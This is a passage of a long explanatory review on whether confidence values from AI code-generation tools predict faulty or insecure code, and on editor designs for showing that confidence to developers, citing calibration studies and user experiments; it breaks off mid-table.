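```

Here 120 of the 200 edits are right, so the base rate is 0.6. Always answering 0.6 gives a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The tool's skill is (0.24 − 0.25) / 0.24, or −0.04, so it does slightly worse than always answering 0.6. A perfect tool would have a skill of 1.

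Now suppose the tool gives the first hundred edits 0.7 instead of 0.9 and leaves the others at 0.5:

| Confidence values | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.23 | +0.04 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

Always answering 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives a developer no reason to check one edit before another. ECE does not distinguish it from the values in the middle row, but the skill score does. For comparison, Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats a skill score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that one news site's World Cup predictions scored about 0.13.

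ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins and how many edits each bin holds, whereas the Brier score needs no bins. If a tool gives 20 edits a confidence of 0.7 and that value is accurate, 12 to 16 of them could easily turn out right, and ECE would count any difference from 14 as calibration error.

Researchers often also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct edit has a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the example, AUROC is 0.60 both before and after the change from 0.9 to 0.7, because the edits stay in the same order.

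### Rescaling

The change from 0.9 to 0.7 is the kind of correction that *Platt scaling* makes. It passes every raw value through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, *w* and *b*:

```
new value = 1 / (1 + e^−(w × raw value + b))
```

The tool's makers choose *w* and *b* to fit edits whose outcomes they know, then test those values on other edits. In the example, *w* = 2.12 and *b* = −1.06 turn 0.9 into 0.7 and leave 0.5 unchanged. A new edit with a raw value of 0.7 would get 0.60.

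Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it needs fairly little data. Spiess and colleagues found that it could take more than 64 labelled examples before rescaling helped, and that the results kept improving into the hundreds. Koohestani and colleagues fitted their scaling on about 20,000 examples. The examples have to resemble the edits the tool will be used on, because a curve fitted to one kind of task can make the confidence values much worse on another. More flexible methods, such as isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls, are more likely to fit noise in a small sample.

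If the raw values contain no information, the best-fitting curve is nearly flat and gives every edit a confidence of about the base rate. Spiess and colleagues call this *bucket collapse*. The ECE drops almost to zero, which looks like a success, and only the skill score shows that the tool does no better than predicting the base rate for every edit.

A single Platt curve cannot reorder edits (unless *w* is negative, which reverses them all). Lin and colleagues therefore group similar edits and fit a separate curve to each group. The same raw value can then map to 0.8 for a routine change and 0.5 for an unusual one. The method needs enough labelled edits in every group. Edits that fit no group either keep their raw value or go through the general curve.

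Rathnasuriya and Yang studied models that classify code as faulty or vulnerable, and found that rescaling often improved the calibration scores without improving decisions about which predictions to accept. The same could happen at the postage shop. If it merges the higher-scoring hundred edits without review, it lets in 30 wrong ones whether the tool labels the hundred 0.9 or 0.7, so rescaling helps only if someone decides to check the edits because of the lower number.

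## How well confidence values predict which code is wrong

If a tool's makers have rescaled its confidence values on similar code, the values can predict whether code passes its tests somewhat better than the average pass rate does. They barely predict whether a developer will accept a suggestion, and the models tested so far were badly overconfident about security.

Most results below are Brier skill scores, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average rate and 1 is perfect. For well-calibrated values, the score also shows how far apart the values are. If a third of all completions pass their tests, a calibrated tool with a skill score of 0.15 could give half the completions a confidence of 0.15 and the other half 0.52, which would help a developer decide what to read closely. With a skill score of 0.02, the two values would be 0.27 and 0.40.

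### Passing tests

Spiess and colleagues provide the baseline, using three older models: GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2. The models completed lines in 1,988 functions from open-source Python projects, wrote short functions for programming exercises, and repaired one-line bugs. These are GPT-3.5's skill scores before and after Platt scaling:

| Source of the confidence value | Lines in real projects | Short exercises | Bug repairs |
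|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | −0.03 → 0.07 | −1.70 → 0.15 | −0.50 → 0.03 |
| Average token probability | −0.87 → 0.08 | −0.18 → −0.02 | −2.94 → 0.02 |
| Probability of answering "True" | −0.15 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.14 | −0.34 → 0.01 |
| A number the model states | −0.92 → 0.00 | −0.24 → −0.05 | −2.09 → 0.00 |

Code counted as correct if it passed the tests, except for bug repairs, which had to match the developer's fix exactly. Nearly all the raw confidence values predicted correctness less well than using the average success rate every time, mostly because they were too high or, for the product of token probabilities on longer code, too low. Rescaling corrected this, so the remaining differences reflect how much information the values contained. For lines in real projects, token probabilities contained a little and the model's rating of its own work contained none. The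 exercises column is based on only 164 problems, so its best scores are rough estimates.

GPT-3.5's assessments of code became useful when the prompt included similar examples. Spiess and colleagues showed the model five earlier completions and whether each had passed its tests. Five random examples did not help, but five chosen for their similarity to the code being assessed raised the rescaled skill from 0 to 0.15. A tool could collect such examples by logging its users' test runs. The examples in the experiment came from the same 50 projects as the code being assessed, so a tool might do worse on a project it has no examples from.

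The rescaling carried over only between similar tasks. A rescaling fitted on one set of exercises worked almost as well on another, with an average skill of 0.12 instead of 0.14. A rescaling fitted on line completions and applied to the exercises reduced skill from 0.12 to −1.28. GPT-3.5 passed about a third of the line completions but about two thirds of the exercises, so even the average pass rate built into the rescaling was far too low for the exercises.

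### Acceptance by developers

The largest study by far is Koohestani and colleagues' analysis of JetBrains editor logs. It covers 24.8 million suggestions in Java, Python and Kotlin that appeared on about 760,000 devices between January and July 2025. Mellum, a JetBrains model with 4 billion parameters, generated all of them, and the confidence values were based on its token probabilities.

To fit the rescaling, the researchers hid passages of existing code, had the model fill them in, and compared the results with the originals. They then applied the correction to the logs. They also tried corrections that kept adapting to each person's accepted and dismissed suggestions:

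| Confidence value | Calibration error (ECE) | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.301 | −0.558 |
| One correction for everyone | 0.092 | −0.015 |
| A correction for each person | 0.066 | +0.020 |
| A correction for each person on each project | 0.068 | +0.013 |

Koohestani and colleagues' general correction made the confidence values much better calibrated, but in all three languages they still predicted acceptance slightly worse than always answering 26%, the overall acceptance rate. Calibration was also uneven, and values in the worst confidence bin were still off by 0.465. These results explain most of the difference between two summaries in the paper that seem to conflict. In the abstract, they write that the correction does not improve the reliability of the confidence values on average. Later they write that it does, and that the result is about as good as the average rate or slightly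 better, but "slightly better" is wrong according to their own table.

Separate corrections for each language gave no consistent gain. Personal corrections beat the average acceptance rate, but their skill was only 0.020, which corresponds to telling a developer that half of the suggestions have a 20% chance of acceptance and the other half 32%. Skill also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 0.107, so many users probably got values that were worse than the average rate. The most active users had an average skill of 0.024 and the least active 0.009. Splitting the data further by project reduced skill where data was scarce, to −0.040 for the least active pairs of person and project.

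The general correction was trained on similarity to hidden code rather than on acceptance, which may have contributed to the low skill. It can't be the main reason, because the personal corrections were trained on acceptance and did only slightly better. Developers also dismiss good suggestions for reasons the model has no information about. Tools often use model confidence to choose which suggestions to show, and if this editor had already withheld the suggestions with the lowest confidence, the rest would have been harder to tell apart.

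The study therefore provides little evidence about whether token probabilities predict *correct* code, but it does show that a large log of user behaviour cannot replace test results.

### Finding the wrong lines

A developer reviewing a long function needs to know where to look. Gros and Devanbu tested how well four methods pick out the lines that need changing, using code from GPT-4o and from the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These are the rescaled skill scores for GPT-4o:

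| Method | All code pooled | HumanEval+ exercises | MBPP+ exercises | LiveCodeBench contest problems | RepoCod GitHub functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Asking the model for a value per line | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Agreement with five extra versions | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

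Probes scored highest on the pooled code. A probe on a larger model scored 0.22 for GPT-4o's code and 0.33 for Qwen's. But part of a probe's pooled score can come from recognising which collection a function belongs to. GPT-4o solved 85% of the HumanEval+ exercises and only 24% of the RepoCod functions, so a method that gives low confidence values to anything resembling RepoCod will appear to predict errors well without identifying any faulty lines.

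The last four columns show scores for each collection separately, which removes that advantage. They are also a harder test for the probe, because Gros and Devanbu trained it only on the other three collections. Its skill fell to 0.08 or less. Rescaling still used labelled lines from the collection under test, so a tool's makers would need some local data to get even these scores.

The RepoCod functions come from popular GitHub projects and are the closest to everyday work. Asking the model for a confidence value worked very well on short exercises but barely worked on these functions. Agreement among versions worked best here, with a skill of 0.19 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Qwen. For GPT-4o, when one line was right and another was wrong, agreement gave the right line a higher value about three-quarters of the time.

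That result may not extend to small faults like the one in the postage function. The labels came from the smallest repair that passed the tests, but the repair models found no such repair for 84 of the 149 labelled failures in RepoCod. For those, Gros and Devanbu compared the failed code with the project's own version, which marked an average of 64% of the failed code's tokens as wrong. Agreement may have scored well partly by identifying functions that needed rewriting. If so, it would be less effective at finding one wrong `>` in an otherwise correct function.

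### Revisions of existing code

Lin and colleagues tested 14 open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 777 bug fixes, 1,041 security fixes and 900 edits made in response to code review comments. After rescaling, confidence values averaged over the whole edit often became nearly the same for every edit, while the minimum token probability rarely did.

The study does not include skill scores, but its success rates and Brier scores imply them. These are approximate medians across the models, using the minimum token probability and one Platt curve for each combination of model, task and outcome:

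| Revision | Outcome | Implied skill |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Matches the developer's fix exactly | 0.19 |
| Bug fix | Brings the code closer to the developer's fix | 0.15 |
| Security fix | Brings the code closer to the developer's fix | 0.10 |
| Security fix | Clears the scanner's warning without triggering another | 0 |
| Review edit | Matches the developer's edit exactly | 0.10 |
| Review edit | Brings the code closer to the developer's edit | 0.02 |

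The two rows for security fixes cover the same edits. Token probabilities had some success at predicting whether a fix would resemble the developer's, but they didn't predict whether it would pass the scanner. This makes sense, because developers' fixes are often the expected ones. But a reviewer wants to know whether the fix works, and a working fix can look quite different from the developer's.

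For bug and security fixes, the rescaling still worked on projects outside the training data, with calibration errors of 0.08 or less. For review edits, the errors were mostly between 0.13 and 0.26. Low token probabilities are less informative for review edits because a reviewer's comment can have many good answers, whereas a scanner's warning usually has one obvious fix. The training and test data also differed more for review edits, since the training edits came from a large public collection and Gemini 2.5 Pro had reworded the test edits to make them unfamiliar to the models.

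Fitting separate curves to groups of similar edits helped most with these review edits. For predicting whether an edit got closer to the developer's, the median calibration error fell from about 0.18 to 0.09, and the implied skill rose from 0.02 to about 0.08. The true gain may be smaller, because Lin and colleagues tried up to 30 grouping settings and reported those that calibrated best.

### Security

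Overconfidence matters most in security, where a fault can stay hidden until somebody exploits it. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested three models, which generated 36,000 Python code samples for 100 tasks prone to security mistakes. Code counted as secure only if it passed its ordinary tests and withstood a set of attacks. Each model also produced an estimate of how likely its code was to be secure.

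| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, as a share of all code | 14% | 17% | 6% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Insecure code with a confidence of 0.8 or more, as a share of all code | 34% | 18% | 38% |
| Insecure code, as a share of code with a confidence of 0.8 or more | at least 71% | at least 51% | at least 86% |

The last row follows from the first and third. Even if GPT-4o-mini had given a high value to every secure piece of code, 34 out of every 48 high-confidence pieces would have been insecure. Siddiq and colleagues report about 33% for GPT-4o-mini, but they divide by all the code, not just the high-confidence pieces, so their figure understates the risk of trusting a high value.

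Two other methods looked better than they were. One had almost no calibration error, but its confidence value was the share of 20 versions that passed the tests and withstood the attacks, and a tool that can run those checks doesn't need the estimate. The other had the model list possible weaknesses before giving a number. At the most random sampling setting, this cut GPT-4o-mini's calibration error to about 0.07, but its Brier score was still 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.11 from always giving the average rate.

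Siddiq and colleagues also found smaller calibration errors for security than for ordinary correctness, and concluded that models estimate security more reliably. A simpler explanation is that most of the code was insecure, and the models' average confidence that it was secure was much lower than their average confidence that it worked, which was above 0.9. Those lower values would be closer to the truth whether or not the models could tell secure code from insecure code.

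### Larger edits and newer models

The same study includes the test closest to multi-file edits of those covered here. The models received descriptions of 125 real vulnerabilities, along with relevant files from each project, and wrote patches in C, Java, PHP or Python. Only 7% to 16% of the patches were secure, depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini gave a confidence of 0.8 or more to nearly every insecure patch it wrote. Calibration errors were between 0.60 and 0.89 (the exact figures differ between two tables in the paper).

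The problem was partly that many patches did not build. Among those that did, the calibration error was about 0.5. In the Python experiment, discarding code that failed its ordinary tests also reduced the error, by 31% to 39%. A tool should therefore build the code and run the tests before it shows a confidence value, since those checks are easy and catch many of the overconfident failures. The confidence values for the remaining code would still be much too high.

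Each of these patches was a single reply from a model that could not run anything. None of the studies in this section tested a current frontier model or an agent that edits many files and runs tests as it works. The experiments by Kaddour and colleagues did use agents, including one built on GPT-5.2-Codex, which is also no longer current.

It is hard to guess how well newer systems' confidence values would predict errors. A stronger model may judge code better, but an agent that runs the tests will already have fixed the faults they reveal. The mistakes that remain, like the boundary error in the postage function, are harder to predict. A new model also changes how often edits are right. If a tool's makers fitted their correction when 50% of edits were right, and a new model gets 80% right, the confidence values may be far too low until they refit the correction.

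### Where a number is good enough to show

A confidence value is worth showing if it beats the average rate on code from new projects and tells the developer something that the tool could not find out by running a check. By that standard, the evidence supports only a few uses:

| What the value predicts | Unit of code | Good enough to show? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | A completed line or short function | Yes, as a rough level, after rescaling on similar code |
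| Needing a change | A line within a function | Possibly, as a mark for where to look first, if it comes from agreement among versions |
| Acceptance by the developer | A completion | No |
| Clearing a scanner's warning | A fix | No, the tool should run the scanner |
| Being secure | A function or a multi-file patch | No |
| Passing tests | An agent's edit across many files | Not on present evidence |

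Even the first two uses do not justify an exact percentage. A tool with a skill of 0.15 to 0.19 can separate more doubtful code from less doubtful code, but the difference between confidence values of 0.71 and 0.76 means very little. The tool's makers would also have to keep collecting test results to refit the correction.

High confidence values need particular caution. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 13 measures of uncertainty on models that classify code as faulty or vulnerable, and found that even the strongest did little to separate right from wrong among the most confident answers. When only the few most confident answers were accepted, a handful of mistakes could change the error rate a great deal. These models judged existing code, so the result may not hold for AI edits, but the security experiments also found many failures at values of 0.8 and above. Low values can justify marking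 lines for checking, but edits with high values still need to be read before merging.

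## Showing confidence in the editor

Highlighting doubtful code changes what developers do only if the highlighted code plausibly needs changing. In the main experiment on highlighting, highlights based on token probabilities made no measurable difference. Highlighting the tokens that other programmers had changed sped up repairs but did not reliably improve the code. In a later experiment, programmers who saw alternatives and explanations alongside the highlights left about a third fewer security holes.

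### The highlighting experiment

Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited 30 programmers at a large American technology company, 16 of whom had never used an AI completion tool. Each programmer did three short Python exercises, with up to ten minutes for each. Every exercise started from a faulty AI completion, which the programmer had to fix and could check with unit tests at any time. One completion had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens to which the model had given a low probability, and one had highlights on the tokens that people were most likely to edit. The researchers randomised the order of the exercises and the display used for each.

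Both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of text (205 and 203 characters across the three exercises), so the comparison mainly tests the effect of their placement.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely-to-be-edited tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
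| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Participants were about a minute faster when the highlights marked code likely to be edited than when they marked low-probability code, a statistically significant difference. The gain over no highlights was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.066). The time limit probably shrank both differences, because it cut off more people in the two slower groups.

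The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.145), but with only 30 participants, a real improvement could easily fail to reach significance. The scores also largely reflect who ran out of time. In two of the exercises, everyone who finished within ten minutes passed every test.

Highlighting changed which tokens people edited. When participants saw highlights on the tokens marked as likely to be edited, they left 35.3% of those tokens unchanged, compared with 53.5% when they saw no highlights. They left 73.9% of the low-probability tokens unchanged with highlights and 76.8% without, so highlighting those tokens had little effect. This suggests that programmers don't change code just because it is highlighted.

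The low-probability marks mostly fell where the model had several acceptable ways to continue. They covered words that begin a new piece of code, such as `class`, `if` and `return`, comparison operators, and new variable names. In an exercise called Ugly Number, the completion contained non-Python syntax, including the keyword `end`. The marks did not cover these errors, although they did cover a correct `def`. One participant remembered seeing a highlight on every second or third line and said they had ignored all the highlights.

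The other highlights came from the edit model described earlier. It already had six programmers' repairs of the same completions, and it highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. Real tools don't have such repairs and must predict faults in new code, so they will do worse than these highlights, which were close to the best possible.

The completions came from OpenAI's Codex in June 2022. Current models rarely make mistakes like the stray `end`, and an ordinary editor underlines them anyway. The test interface gave little help with such errors, and one participant valued the highlights partly for that reason. A highlight might help more with subtler faults, such as the `>` in line 8 of the postage function, because nothing else in the editor marks them, or it might help less, because the developer still has to work out what is wrong.

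Results from an exercise called Base 7 also weakly suggest that participants relied too much on the highlights. The completion added an extra `0` to every answer, and only that `0` was marked as likely to be edited. Deleting it was enough to pass all the tests, but the code still failed in one case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine participants with this highlight submitted the faulty code, as did three of the ten with low-probability highlights and two of the eleven with none. These numbers are too small and too similar to show that highlights caused the mistake. But the three with the single highlight submitted after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 7.53 minutes for those with no highlights and 9.05 for those with low-probability ones. In interviews, several participants said they had assumed unmarked code was correct.

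### Token, line or whole edit

Much of the evidence on how a display should look comes from asking developers what they would like. After the exercises, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed their participants pictures of five other designs. Wang and colleagues showed 12 developers animated slides of possible displays. Koohestani and colleagues, who also analysed the JetBrains logs, sketched displays with three professional designers, interviewed five developers about the options, and surveyed 153 developers about two static mock-ups. None of these people used the proposed designs for real work.

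On the postage function, the three main choices of unit might look like this:

```
Token              8      if total [>] 50:

Line         ▒▒▒▒  8      if total > 50:

Whole edit   shipping_cost()    medium confidence
```

Developers generally disliked a single confidence score for a whole edit because it doesn't show which parts to check. A low-scoring edit can also be useful. One developer whom Wang and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a suggestion with a 20% score may need only five lines changed, which still saves time. A single score might help someone decide whether to discard an edit unread. One participant in the highlighting experiment expected to discard low-scoring edits this way, which would be a mistake for an edit that needed only a small repair.

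Token marks are the most precise, but they clutter the screen, and a token often makes little sense alone. A participant in the highlighting experiment observed that if one token is wrong, everything after it may be wrong too. Several participants suggested marking a line, or a block that does one job. The five developers Koohestani and colleagues interviewed also preferred marks covering several lines. A line is a sensible default because it takes only a few seconds to read and is the smallest unit for which there is some evidence that confidence values predict faults.

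Wang and colleagues also tried a much coarser signal, a coloured indicator of how familiar the model was with the language and libraries in the current file. Some developers said that low familiarity would make them more careful. The indicator could be useful for an unusual library, but it would be the same for all ten lines of the postage function.

Highlighting cannot mark missing code. If the postage function had left out express delivery, there would be no faulty line to shade. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest a symbol in the margin where something may be missing. That could help when the gap has an obvious place, but the tool would first have to detect the gap, and token probabilities describe only the tokens the model wrote.

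### Shading, words or a number

Participants in the highlighting experiment almost unanimously rejected exact numbers, even when these appeared only on hover. One said that 80% and 90% felt much the same. The developers Wang and colleagues interviewed also found numbers hard to interpret, and one said they would choose a lower-scoring suggestion if it suited their needs better.

Developers lose little without the exact figures, because even the better confidence values are reliable only as rough levels. Some participants liked two or three strengths of shading, which would show them where to start in a hundred lines of code.

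Only the five interviews support Koohestani and colleagues' conclusion that developers clearly prefer colour-coded signals without numbers. The JetBrains survey could not compare colours with numbers, because both of its mock-ups used colour. It compared two places to put the signal. One mock-up added a yellow marker to an autocompletion, with a message on hovering. The other shaded doubtful lines in yellow inside a panel of code generated from a request.

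Of the 148 developers counted in the reported percentages, 51.4% preferred the panel, 37.2% preferred the autocompletion marker and 11.5% wanted neither. Both designs had median ratings of 3 out of 5 for usefulness, 3 for effect on trust and 2 for disruption. The panel's lead may be due more to its longer edits than to how it displayed confidence, since guidance is more useful to a developer in a long block than in half a line.

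Unlike colour alone, words can make clear what the signal means. Some participants in the highlighting experiment took "uncertain" to mean "wrong" and wondered why the tool would show them a mistake it had already found. A label such as "may fail tests" specifies the possible outcome and makes clear that the code could still be right. Even with such a label, a developer may not know what to do next. Participants complained that they couldn't tell from a highlight whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite the line, and many wanted a reason beside each mark.

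### Always visible or on demand

The designers who worked with Koohestani and colleagues recommended showing very little by default and giving details on request. The mark itself should still be visible from the start, because a developer who doesn't doubt line 8 has no reason to request it, and one who does can test an order of exactly 50 without it. The reason for the mark and any alternatives can wait until the developer selects it.

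Marks also go out of date. Once the developer changes `>` to `>=`, the shading on line 8 refers to code that no longer exists. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed participants a design that recalculated the highlights as they typed, and most found it distracting. They preferred to update the marks with a button, or have them update only after large changes. A simple compromise would be to remove the mark from a line as soon as someone edits it and recalculate the rest on request.

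A display of past performance is better suited to being shown on demand. Wang and colleagues sketched a dashboard that compared how often a developer accepted suggestions in different files with the tool's confidence in those files. Some developers thought it would help them form realistic expectations, and one wanted it broken down by programming topic. Others found the statistics hard to interpret or asked for advice they could act on. One worried that employers would use the data to evaluate staff. The dashboard could also show a good record to a developer who accepts many faulty suggestions.

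### Offering alternatives

A tool can show what else the model might have written at a doubtful point. On the postage function, selecting the mark might open a list like this invented one:

```
 8      if total > 50:
           current:      >     an order of exactly 50 pays postage
           alternative:  >=    an order of exactly 50 ships free
```

The list shows how the two symbols differ in practice, so the developer can compare that difference with the shop's rule without having to think of the critical case themselves.

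*HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that records the other tokens the model considered at each step of a completion. For each alternative token, the model writes the rest of the line. A second, smaller model then explains how that line differs from the original, classifies the change as significant, minor or incorrect, and scores its importance. HILDE combines the importance scores with the first model's uncertainty to decide what to highlight, so a choice between two variable names gets little weight even if the model was very unsure, while a choice between a safe and an unsafe function stands out. The developer can open the list of alternatives at a highlight and pick one, and the model then rewrites the code that follows.

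The researchers tested HILDE with 18 programmers, 16 of them students. Each did two security-related tasks with HILDE and two with an ordinary assistant. The ordinary assistant used the same model and could show up to five complete versions of the code, but without highlights or explanations. Nobody told the participants to focus on security.

| | Ordinary assistant | HILDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of vulnerabilities | 3.89 | 2.67 |
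| Deliberate security repairs, out of 42 | 29% | 71% |
| Average time before accepting a completion | 36 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Average time per task | 396 seconds | 515 seconds |
| Confidence in the solution, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

The 31% drop in vulnerabilities was statistically significant (p = 0.01), as was the longer time before accepting. The increase in time per task narrowly missed significance. Participants did not report a significantly higher mental workload, although a few found the number of options overwhelming.

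This is a better result for code quality than that of the highlighting experiment, but the study design doesn't show which part of HILDE was responsible. Participants got highlights, alternatives and explanations together, and the instructions to the second model favoured security. The researchers also chose tasks in which the model was likely to write insecure code. In the password task, the ordinary assistant suggested only a fast method of scrambling passwords that attackers can exploit, and every participant who used that assistant ended up with an insecure solution. HILDE listed stronger methods, so part of the gain came from showing people a safe option.

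Five participants misread the ordinary assistant's five versions, assuming that a pattern was standard or correct because it kept recurring. If a tool shows several versions without comment, a mistake the model makes every time can look like good practice.

Developers can also stop searching too early when they are shown a list of alternatives. In one task, participants had to make sure a file was inside a permitted folder. Those using HILDE often chose an option that blocked one way out of the folder but still allowed another through symbolic links (entries that redirect to a different file). None of them used the function that would have blocked both. One participant using the ordinary assistant fixed the problem fully after reading the documentation.

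Anaya González and colleagues write that participants trusted AI code significantly more with HILDE, but the averages they report are lower with HILDE (3.39) than without it (3.72). This discrepancy doesn't affect the security results, but the study can't be used as evidence that showing alternatives raises trust.

Participants in the highlighting experiment had rejected a similar idea, a list of alternative tokens, saying that typing the correction would be faster. Several added that alternatives for a whole line or block would be more useful, and HILDE comes close to that by previewing the rest of the line. But HILDE needs access to the model's alternative tokens, which many providers don't give, and many extra model calls for each completion.

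### Withholding suggestions

When a suggestion is very doubtful, the editor can simply not show it. Participants in the highlighting experiment preferred this to a suggestion covered in marks. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, work out when it saves time. Showing a suggestion costs the time to read it, plus any wait for it to appear. If the developer accepts it, they save the difference between writing the code themselves and tidying up the suggestion. Showing it is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above this level:

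```
reading time + waiting time
-------------------------------------
time to write − time to tidy up
```

Suppose reading takes 10 seconds, waiting 1, writing 60 and tidying up 20. The threshold is then 11 / 40, or 27.5%. In practice, reading time is very hard to predict, so the researchers estimated only the chance of acceptance and set a fixed limit on the share of hidden suggestions that the developer would have wanted.

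They tested the method on two weeks of logs from 535 Python programmers at Microsoft, who had seen about 169,000 Copilot suggestions. It could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and developers had rejected 94.7% of those. It could have made about half of these decisions before the model generated the suggestion, which also saves computing time. A more aggressive setting would have hidden 52.9%, of which developers had rejected 91.3%.

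Those percentages understate the losses, because developers accepted only 22.5% of suggestions. The cautious setting would have hidden about 6% of the accepted suggestions, and the aggressive one about 20%. The test was also retrospective, so it can't show whether developers would have worked faster.

Withholding a faulty suggestion that the developer would have rejected anyway saves time but keeps no error out of the program. The dangerous suggestions are faulty ones that look good enough to accept, and a filter trained to predict which suggestions developers will accept lets those through.

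Such filters may depend on the developer and the editor rather than on the code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports 92% accuracy on a balanced set of accepted and rejected suggestions, but the most important predictors were the editor version and how often the developer had accepted suggestions before. In a smaller study of 21 programmers, Mozannar and colleagues also found that knowing what the programmer was doing at the time, such as thinking or reading documentation, raised prediction accuracy from 62% to 84%.

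Using acceptance to choose *which* suggestion to show can also favor very short ones. Mozannar and colleagues cut off correct solutions to 164 exercises at different points and gave their model at least the first line as context. The model often gave the highest score to a tiny fragment, and for at least 40 exercises that fragment was just the first token. Short fragments are easy to accept because they contain little to object to. A developer should still be able to call up a hidden suggestion with a key, whatever the filter learns from.

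### Setting the threshold for a flag

If the tool does show an edit, it has to decide whether to flag it for checking. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and finds 60% of errors, and an error that gets through costs 120 minutes to deal with later. Suppose also that the developer accepts unflagged edits without checking them. A flag is worthwhile if the expected saving is greater than the cost of the check:

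```
chance of error × 0.6 × 120 minutes  >  2 minutes
chance of error                      >  2 / 72  =  2.8%
```

An edit with a confidence value of 0.97 would get a flag, and one with 0.98 would not.

Very few edits may fall below such a low threshold. Suppose 80 of every 100 edits are right, and a well-calibrated tool has a skill score of 0.15, similar to the better results for short pieces of code. The tool could divide the edits into two equal groups, one with a 4.5% chance of error and the other with a 35.5% chance. At a threshold of 2.8%, it flags both groups. The outcome depends heavily on what a missed error costs:

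| Cost of a missed error | Flag above this chance of error | What gets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 33% | The doubtful half |
| 30 minutes | 11% | The doubtful half |
| 120 minutes | 2.8% | Everything |
| 480 minutes | 0.7% | Everything |

At 120 minutes per missed error, checking all 100 edits is worthwhile. It takes 200 minutes and finds 12 of the 20 errors, which saves 1,440 minutes. But if every edit has a flag, the flags don't help the developer choose which edits to check, and a written rule to check everything would work just as well.

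The calculation also assumes that developers check the hundredth flag as carefully as the first. That assumption can fail quickly, as the participant who ignored all the low-probability highlights shows. If flags become so common that developers only glance at the code, their checks will no longer find 60% of errors, and the estimated savings will disappear.

Marking lines instead of whole edits doesn't avoid the problem. If a fifth of ten-line functions contain one wrong line, the average line has a 2% chance of being wrong. A line is also quicker to check than a whole edit, which lowers the threshold. At 15 seconds a line, it falls from 2.8% to 0.35%, well below the average line's 2%.

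When developers have limited attention, it makes more sense to rank the edits and mark only as many as they can check properly. With time for ten checks, a developer who picks edits at random will find 1.2 errors on average, and one who picks from the doubtful half will find 2.1. HILDE takes a similar approach. In early trials, too many highlights overwhelmed people, so its designers adjusted the settings until only a handful of points stood out in each completion.

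Ranking also works with less accurate confidence values, because they only have to put edits in roughly the right order. A fixed threshold of 2.8% requires the tool to distinguish a 2% chance of error from a 4% chance, and tools have been least dependable at high confidence values.

All five developers whom Koohestani and colleagues interviewed wanted to set the threshold themselves, and participants in the highlighting experiment asked for a slider. A slider is a reasonable way to choose how many marks to see. It is less suitable for deciding how much risk a project takes, because whoever moves it may not be the one who deals with the missed errors. A team could set a lower threshold for code that handles payments, where checking everything may be justified, and a higher one for code that sets the colours of a chart.

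### Effects on the developer's own confidence

A display can also change how sure developers are of their own judgement. The best evidence comes from an experiment outside programming, reported in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 270 people in the United States to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age and occupation. Participants made 40 guesses alone, 40 with an AI system and 40 more alone, and rated their confidence in each guess.

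In the middle round, participants gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%. The gap between participants' average confidence and the AI's narrowed by about 0.4 standard deviations during this round, and it stayed narrower in the last round, when the AI was no longer available. Participants were right only 64% of the time when they worked alone, and this did not improve, so confidence near 80% was too high for most of them.

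Immediate feedback on whether each answer was right weakened the effect. Among people who got this feedback, confidence in the last round was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Every participant worked with the AI, so some of the change might have happened with practice alone.

The effect could be stronger or weaker in programming, where a developer can run the code. Tests give the kind of feedback that weakened the effect, but only for the faults they cover. If a developer sees high confidence values all day and their tests never try an order of exactly 50, they could become more confident without getting better at spotting boundary errors.

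### When the displayed confidence is wrong

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier experiments on miscalibrated confidence displays, each with 126 participants. Participants identified photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answers. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

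In the first experiment, nobody told participants whether the confidence values were accurate:

| Average confidence shown | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
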